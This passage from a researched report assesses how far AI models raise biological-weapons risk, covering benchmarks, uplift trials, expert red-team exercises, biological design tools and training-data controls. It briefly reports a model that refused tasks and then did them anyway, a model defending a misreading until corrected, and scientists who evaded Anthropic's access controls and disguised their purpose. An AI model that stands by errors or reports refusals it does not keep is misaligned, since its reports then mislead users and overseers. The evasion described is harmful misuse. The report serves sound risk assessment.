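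The agent results were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three ABC-Bench tasks but set no records. SecureBio's reviewers saw strong biological reasoning alongside elementary mistakes, such as faulty indentation in a Python script. On ABLE, the model refused so often that it completed few runs. In those, it performed about as well as other leading models, but SecureBio considered the sample too small for firm conclusions.

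Even counting the refusals was difficult, because in some ABLE runs GPT-5.5 said that it could not help and then partly or fully completed the task. Neither of SecureBio's scores measures the model's ability well. The adjusted score drops all runs like these and so ignores some correct work, while the unadjusted score counts genuine refusals as failures.

Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one of the models proposed experiments that largely matched a follow-up study that had not yet been published. It also misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the biologist pointed it out. A novice without the expertise to catch such an error may spend weeks on work that depends on it.

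Later models have not improved on every test. GPT-6 Astra set a new VCT record in September, but it scored 61.6% on the test of rare specialist knowledge, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities. The models' progress in biology may have slowed, or the tests may no longer be able to measure it.

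### When a test stops telling models apart

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that every publicly described benchmark it reviewed had rapidly saturated, including those designed around practical laboratory skills. In ABC-Bench, two models got full marks for the robot task in all ten runs, so the task can't be used to tell which of them is better or whether a successor has improved.

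A model can score 58% on the VCT, higher than every virologist, and still have plenty of room to improve. But a test may run out of useful questions long before anyone reaches 100% if some of the remaining questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of 156 questions based on unpublished protocols, GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI already thinks the test may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it, along with the Gryphon questions.

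An average score hides which questions still do any work. Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, examines them one at a time. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and exp is the exponential function. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success, P, rises as ability passes difficulty. P is one half when ability equals difficulty.

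On a question with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 2, a model of ability 1 has about an 18% chance of answering correctly, and a model of ability 3 has about an 82% chance. Ten such questions would usually be enough to tell the models apart, since they would average about two and eight correct answers. If the question were easy instead, with b = -2, the chances would be about 99% and 99.9%, so the result would give almost no evidence of which model is stronger. Even on a hundred of these easy questions, the models' expected scores would differ by only about one mark.

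Discrimination also matters. If the hard question were badly worded and had a discrimination (a) of 0.3, the same two models would have 43% and 57% chances of answering correctly, so the weaker one would often get it right when the stronger one got it wrong.

Software estimates the models' abilities and the question parameters together from a record of which models got which questions right, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard beforehand. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to 192 language models and over 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It reports that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance.

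*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) used item response theory to assess what biology benchmarks can still measure in new models. Many of the tasks no longer gave useful information, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still distinguished between the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

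Average scores can therefore make progress look smaller than it is. On a test with 80 of the easy questions above and 20 of the hard ones, the model of ability 1 would score about 83% and the model of ability 3 about 96%, a difference of 13 points. On the hard questions alone, the difference would be 64 points. If the hard questions matter most for risk, developers should report scores on them separately.

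Item response theory measures how difficult a question is, not how dangerous the knowledge it tests is. A question may be hard because it concerns obscure biology that no attacker would need. Ellison and colleagues used a separate classification of tasks to interpret the results, but the link between those tasks and real harm remains theoretical.

The basic method also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one question does not change the chance of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. TroubleshootingBench is probably one of them, because it has three questions on each protocol, and a model that misunderstands the protocol may miss all three.

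Developers have responded to saturation with harder tests, often based on unpublished experiments. In one OpenAI test, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the provisional warning level of 0.60. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further additions from November, including a test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. These tests leave room for higher scores, but most are private. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data and avoids spreading dangerous information, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the tests measure.

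### From a correct answer to a working experiment

None of these scores measures hands-on skill. In a troubleshooting question, an expert has already selected the relevant facts, while a person in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. AISI's photographs make this easier, but someone still has to take the right photograph. The person must then carry out the advice with good technique.

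SecureBio tried ABC-Bench's robot task on a real machine, using o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model wrote the control code, and the robot successfully joined pieces of DNA in all three attempts. The model relied on a human assistant, who supplied the manufacturer's instructions, photographs of the equipment and the position of each ingredient, and passed error messages back to it. The experiment shows that an AI's code can work outside a simulation, given a stocked laboratory and someone who knows how to prepare it.

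The scores also don't measure access to materials. The robot experiment used a commercial kit in an existing laboratory, and written tests assume that any materials mentioned in a question are available. SecureBio says that ABC-Bench did not test many significant barriers, and that the results do not show AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon.

The tests also don't measure how well people can use a model's answers. A model that scores 58% on the VCT gets 42% of the questions wrong, and a novice may be unable to tell which. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that models do increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but that it remains unclear whether they help novices perform better. Only trials with human participants can answer that question.

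## Does AI help people carry out dangerous laboratory work?

AI helps people a great deal with written plans and computer-based biology, but the best evidence from real laboratories shows at most a modest benefit. In the largest published hands-on trial, beginners using AI models completed a difficult series of tasks about as rarely as beginners with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with trained scientists.

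### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials are designed like medical trials. Researchers recruit people of similar ability and randomly give some an AI model and others only ordinary internet tools. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated or computer-literate might all pick the AI, making it hard to separate the model's effect from their own ability and effort. Both groups then attempt the same task. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so the task is usually a harmless one that requires similar skills. Graders judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

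*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Apart from safety training, the organisers gave them only goals, so participants had to find out how to reach each one and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

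Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, including videos, textbooks and forums that they could read but not post to. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group.

Three core tasks simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two couriers collected both groups' samples under coded names and shuffled them together before the assessors saw them. Participants knew whether they had AI, which no trial of this kind can hide from them.

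Researchers report the outcome as a ratio or a difference. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, which is a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 13.5 percentage points. It helps to have both, because a ratio can look large when hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

### Four successes against five

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse, but the ratio would have been 1.18 if two more people in that group had finished.

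A 95% confidence interval shows how much room chance leaves. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. For a ratio of two success rates, a common approximation starts with the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

SE = √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n)

Here a and b are the numbers of successes, and m and n are the sizes of the two groups. With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, SE is about 0.65. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by exp(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6, gives a range from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a more refined method, which gives 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

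Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. More participants alone would not have helped. With 7,700 people in each group but still only four and five successes, the SE would be 0.67. With more participants and ten times as many successes (40 of 770 and 50 of 760), the range would have narrowed to between 0.53 and 1.18.

The organisers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence against a moderate one.

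### Signs of a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, which included measuring liquids accurately and a final analysis of genetic material, in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. These figures deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew how few people had finished.

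AI helped most clearly with growing cells. People with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But in the full group, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance. Leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created, and when a study compares several tasks, one could easily show a gain by chance.

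The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. AI helped more people start and get further, though few finished within the eight weeks. A determined attacker could keep going after eight weeks, so this progress matters more than the final count suggests.

On the other hand, the trial left out several obstacles. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. Even the nine people who finished did not show that they could set up a laboratory and complete such a project by themselves. The trial also did not measure whether AI would have helped more or less with the obstacles it left out.

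### Larger gains on paper and on screen

In Anthropic's best-known trial, from 2025, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive written plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

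Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues say such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can shift an average noticeably. A higher mark also doesn't mean a plan would work. In an earlier trial of the same kind, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

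Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Most of them did one long task, and the researchers assigned each person to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

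Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that novices with AI match experts who have time to think. A few participants found some of the public test questions online, so the researchers cut one test short.

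| Trial | Participants | Work | Models | Result with AI, relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Written plan, up to two days | Claude Opus 4 | Marks 2.53 times as high |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based tasks, up to 13 hours | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times more accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Mid-2025 models from three developers | 0.79 times as likely to finish |

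Written trials with trained biologists have also shown larger gains over time. In January 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a virology protocol trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with the model, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The tasks differed, so these figures do not give a rate of improvement.

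### Why a better plan may not lead to a finished experiment

Part of the gap between written and laboratory results comes from how they are scored. Suppose a workable plan needs ten essential elements, and people without AI get three right while people with AI get six. The score doubles, but both plans would still fail. The laboratory trial's main result counted only participants who completed all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, the benefit of AI was easier to see.

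Written tasks also don't include the laboratory work itself. A novice can get full marks on a written task by copying a model's correct answer without understanding it, but copying is not enough in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so in some cases the novices would have done better by copying.

Participants in the laboratory trial also struggled to get useful help from the models. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. The AI group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

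The models also gave bad advice, frequently recommending the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and confirmed that the models had often been wrong. This weakness may not show up in benchmarks because experts write the questions, and beginners may ask much vaguer ones.

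Models have since improved. The trial mainly used systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. All were well over a year old by December 2026. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen from o3's 44% to the 59% that Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models also gave more accurate advice on the kind of problem the novices had failed to solve.

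Developers now test whether a model can do more of the laboratory work itself. Turner describes an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own results. In a simulation, no beginner handles the equipment or writes the questions, so it cannot show what a person would achieve with the same model. The 2025 trial is out of date as a measure of current models, but only another trial in which people do the laboratory work could show how much has changed.

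### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep samples free of contamination or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. This has long been a reason to doubt that a text-based model could turn a novice into a capable laboratory worker. If much of this knowledge can't be written down, even a model trained on everything in print would leave a beginner without essential skills.

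In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they list the elements that make a technical project succeed, all of which a language model can describe in words. They say that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance, in conversation, on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

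The evidence is weakest on whether accurate guidance leads to successful work. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models told them, which does not show that a beginner could act on the answers. The explosives case shows that one determined person overcame a technical barrier, but it does not show how many others tried and failed, and chemical synthesis requires different skills from growing a virus. Sceptics can also point to the laboratory trial, where nearly 95% of novices with AI failed to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text, which would explain the popularity of video.

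However, the same trial also contains evidence against the sceptics. The organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it with no teacher and no instructions. If beginners can learn a tacit skill like this from free videos and repeated practice, the lack of a mentor slows them down but does not prevent them from learning it.

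The DNA task, by contrast, had a very low completion rate, and much of the difficulty was in choosing the correct sequences and materials. This knowledge is explicit, meaning that a source can state it in full, but the models of 2025 got it wrong too often. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This finding supports Brent and McKelvey's argument about the future more than their argument about 2024, when models were presumably no better at such advice.

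The two sides therefore have reason to expect different results if the trial is repeated with current models. More people should finish with more accurate models if wrong advice was the main obstacle. If the main obstacle was hands-on skill, novices would still fail at much the same rate despite better instructions. Most participants also failed at virus production, which required them to have succeeded at growing cells first, so the 2025 results cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

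### What experts gain

Novices have the most to learn, but experts can make better use of a model's answers because they can ask precise questions, reject bad answers and do the physical work. A randomised laboratory trial would be the natural way to measure how much a model helps experts, but it would be expensive because it would take weeks and need enough specialists to fill two groups. Developers have relied on written exercises and expert opinion instead.

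In September 2026 Anthropic published the results of two kinds of exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, mostly run on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. In the first, specialists in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop harmful scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4.

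In the second exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent graders scored the specialist teams' plans slightly higher overall but could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

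Anthropic infers that generalists with AI largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge in this task. But with only five teams, the gap between specialists and generalists could easily reflect differences between individuals. All five teams also had the model, so the exercise could not directly measure how much the model helped. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it. This is informative, but it relies on their guess about what they could have done alone.

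The specialists were still clearly better at one thing, catching mistakes. One noticed a trade-off between protective genes that the model had not mentioned. In the wider set of exercises, reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model presented optimistic plans and readily corrected them when a user objected, so its errors tended to remain when users did not know what to object to. For example, a group of Anthropic's science and engineering fellows produced plans that graders rated only marginally feasible.

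Two months later Anthropic ran larger exercises with Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

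Feasibility improved much less. No report produced with Mythos 5.2 or any earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as highly capable at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but says it overestimates how new its ideas are and misjudges which technical details matter. A team may therefore save two or three weeks and still have a plan that would not work. The time saved is an estimate, because no comparable team worked for 15 days without the model.

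Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts who could develop new weapons. But he objects that Anthropic has not said how high a number would have crossed that threshold, and he doubts that exercises of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

The *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's September assessment, notes that most of the company's case rests on the model's failures in human-run exercises, which may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. The review also criticises Anthropic for not asking outside organisations to check its conclusions. The spread in the chemists' ratings supports the concern about the small number of experts. One found the model useless and the other two found it as good as a specialist, so a different choice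 of three could have produced a different result.

### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

Records of real use also provide evidence about experts. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published a threat report about people it had stopped from misusing its models. The report also covered cyberattacks and surveillance, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, CNN, 2026) describes five case studies in biology. The users got around controls that block access from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic said they were working scientists but did not name their institutions or countries. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that raised concern.

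Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether these people meant to cause harm or were doing legitimate science. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That description would also fit a good deal of research on infectious disease. One case involved help with a grant application. Scientists routinely apply for grants, but a state weapons programme might also award them.

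The evasion is some evidence of harmful intent, but it has other possible explanations. A scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. Disguising the purpose of the research is harder to explain innocently, though a researcher whose legitimate questions keep triggering a filter also has a motive to do it.

The cases show that trained scientists want AI models' help with sensitive biology, and that some will break a company's rules to get it. They are not evidence of uplift, because there is no record of what the scientists would have achieved without Claude, or of whether anything they learned from it worked in a laboratory. The figure of 35 also does not indicate how common dangerous research is. Anthropic counted only activity it detected and found worrying, so the count may include many harmless projects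 and miss some dangerous ones.

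## What do AI models built for biological design add to the risk?

The scientists Anthropic blocked were using a general chat model, which can refuse requests and whose developer can see what people ask. Biologists also use specialised models that design proteins, genes and the complete genomes of simple viruses. These models cannot refuse requests, and anyone who downloads one can use it unobserved. They mainly extend what trained scientists can do, so they raise less concern about novices than chatbots do. Researchers have used such models to make new viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody has published an AI-designed virus that infects people.

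### From sequence to sequence

A chat model learns from text which words are likely to come next. A genome language model learns the same kind of pattern from DNA, read as a long text in four letters, and a protein language model learns from the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2, a genome model that anyone can download, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life.

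Users of these models usually enter a sequence instead of a question. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (Merchant, King and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Evo model as a genomic "autocomplete". Given the DNA that surrounds a function of interest, the model proposes new sequences that are likely to have related functions. Other models score a sequence instead of writing one, for example by predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

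The designs can differ greatly from anything in nature. ESM3, a protein model, produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. The same methods help researchers develop drugs and vaccines. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many researchers see a net benefit to biodefence, because the tools can speed up work on antitoxins, diagnostics and treatments.

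A chat model can refuse a dangerous request because the wording often reveals something about its purpose. A string of amino acids reveals much less, and Chan and colleagues point out that sequence models have no notion of intent. Developers therefore have to rely on outside controls, especially limits on who gets access. Once they release a model for download, they can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

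Rules written for chatbots may also miss these tools. Some policies apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. That amount is a good guide to what a chatbot can do, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that many of them need only modest computing power.

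Using a biological design tool well takes knowledge of both biology and computing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explains that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical results. They must then turn the digital design into a working protein, which Rosetta Commons describes as the largest barrier. Skilled users with a laboratory can do all of this, so they have the most to gain. GovAI warns that some tools could make deadlier attacks possible by advancing the science, even if they don't lower the skill needed for an attack.

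### Sixteen viruses that kill bacteria

As recently as 2024, AI-generated virus genomes were easy to tell from real ones. *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences* (Ratcliff, 2024) examined 1,002 genomes from megaDNA, the first publicly available model for generating virus genomes. All were meant to resemble the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Standard software classified only 58% of them as viral, and a simple detector caught 93% of them while wrongly flagging about 2% of natural genomes.

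A year later, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, reported working phages. Their study first appeared in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, with a phage called ΦX174 as the template. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team generated thousands of candidate genomes and filtered them down to nearly 300. They built 285, of which 16 produced phages that reproduced and killed *E. coli* bacteria.

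Some of the 16 outperformed ΦX174 in direct competition. A mixture of the new phages also killed strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174. Doctors might one day use such mixtures to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

Laboratories also gain more than individuals because most designs fail. Only 16 of the 285 designs succeeded, about 5.6%, so a person who could build and test only one would almost certainly fail. If each design had the same independent chance, testing ten would give about a 44% chance of at least one success. The team could test hundreds, and it had the expertise to discard thousands of weaker candidates first.

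These phages are far from being a threat to people. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, notes that they are more than 90% similar to known phages and harm only *E. coli*. The pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that even calling them novel is an exaggeration. On this view, the work was like training a chatbot on many copies of one famous poem, prompting it with the opening line and getting back a loose paraphrase.

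Similarity to known viruses is only partly reassuring. Chan and colleagues cite Black and others, who argue that limited novelty does not remove the safety concern. A near copy of a dangerous virus could also be dangerous, although the model would have added little to what already exists in nature.

The later steps are much harder, and this is the stronger reassurance. Chan and colleagues treat designing a protein, generating a genome, building a viable organism and giving that organism hazardous properties as separate achievements. The phage study reached the third, a viable organism, for one of the simplest kinds of virus. To threaten people on a large scale, a virus would also need several other traits at once, such as the ability to spread between people and withstand their immune defences. Evo 2 also has trouble reproducing the long-range organisation of natural genomes.

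Nobody knows how long those obstacles will last. Allison Berke, an engineer at RAND, told Pappas that researchers have no good sense of whether full ability to design viruses would come six months, a year or longer after the first signs of it.

### Thirteen tools on red

The most detailed survey of biological AI tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. It identified more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries, in eight categories ranging from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Developers released almost as many of these tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

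RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* selected 57 of the most advanced tools for closer assessment. It rated each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a composite score. Thirteen tools were "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 were "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

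Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, so anyone could download and modify them. Of all 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component. In the index, a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with how accessible it was, which suggests that developers were not restricting the riskier tools more than the others. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on the International AI Safety Report, states that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

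The researchers picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the finding that 23% were red does not apply to all 1,100. With only 13 red tools, one more or one fewer open tool would change the open-source share by almost eight percentage points. Availability also counted towards the rating, so some open tools may have been rated red partly because they were open.

A red rating is a reason to test a tool, but it does not show that anyone could cause harm with it. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on testing of the priority tools. RAND is developing a successor to the index to track new tools continuously, because most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research.

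### When an agent runs the tools

A general AI agent can supply some of the expertise that biological design tools normally require. It can pick a tool, prepare the input, run the program and explain the output in plain language. The Frontier Model Forum expects that less skilled people could use tools that were previously beyond them, and that experts could combine several tools to design things that would otherwise be impractical. Making the tools usable by less skilled people requires only an agent that can operate existing software.

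*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven leading models could choose suitable biological tools. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a tool for a given function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario and they had to work out which function was needed.

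The study then tested agents on two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents could run both, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. An expert's knowledge may therefore be less useful for directing an agent than for using the tool directly, at least when the agent's mistakes are in software rather than biology.

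Unreliability matters more in longer projects. For instance, an agent with an 80% chance of getting each step right would complete all five steps of a task only about a third of the time, which fits the uneven multistep results that Mueller and Donoughe reported from the ABLE test. Agents have improved since then. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, working on its own, designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked.

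An agent can also refuse requests that the design tool itself would run. In tests by Lee and colleagues, closed models frequently declined tasks that involved viral proteins or other dual-use work, or a filter blocked the tasks. This protection depends on the developer keeping control of the agent, so it is much weaker for open-weight chat models.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts saw lower barriers for less skilled people and states as the chief threat. The Frontier Model Forum is also concerned about loss of control, because future agents may run parts of a biological workflow with little human involvement, which would make harmful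 activity harder to notice and interrupt.

### The dispute over training data

Developers can try to keep a sequence model that can't refuse requests from learning dangerous things. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, partly to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The omission had a measurable effect. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, and that ESM3 also did worse on virus benchmarks when its developers excluded viral proteins.

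But someone else can train the model on the excluded data. In a later study, researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus evade immunity. Chan and colleagues call the resulting ability modest. In *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac quotes the public health researchers Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who consider the exclusion "commendable" but partly reversible. They see it as an open question how easily and how fully it can be reversed.

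Both sides can use this result, because it shows that one developer's restraint is not enough while the data remain public, but also suggests that the data are important to the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues, some of whom worked on the retraining study, draw the second conclusion and propose controlling the data at the source. They sort biological data into five levels. The lowest level, which contains the vast majority of the data, would have no restrictions, and the highest covers data that could teach a model what makes a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Approved scientists could still analyse sensitive data inside secure computing systems.

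Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed such limits. The proposal focuses on newly created data and would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when scientists most need to share results quickly.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, is much more sceptical of excluding data from training. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points to exclude to prevent a risky prediction, such as increased virulence, while preserving a useful one, such as whether a virus that carries a vaccine is harmless. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. The report recommends that US agencies make more high-quality biological data available for AI.

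Bloomfield and colleagues also oppose broad restrictions, so the two positions partly agree. They differ on whether there is a narrow set of data that, if withheld, would keep a dangerous ability out of a model. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes there is, and that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can work out the dangerous properties from ordinary data, the scheme would need revision. There are signs that models can fill some gaps in their training data. Testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed such sequences from that data.

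On this evidence, withholding data makes the released model less capable but does not reliably stop a skilled person from restoring the ability. Restricting a small amount of new data would hinder research little and could be worthwhile even if it only delayed misuse. Restricting data on whole families of viruses would hinder research far more, and nobody has yet measured the benefit.

### Screening DNA orders

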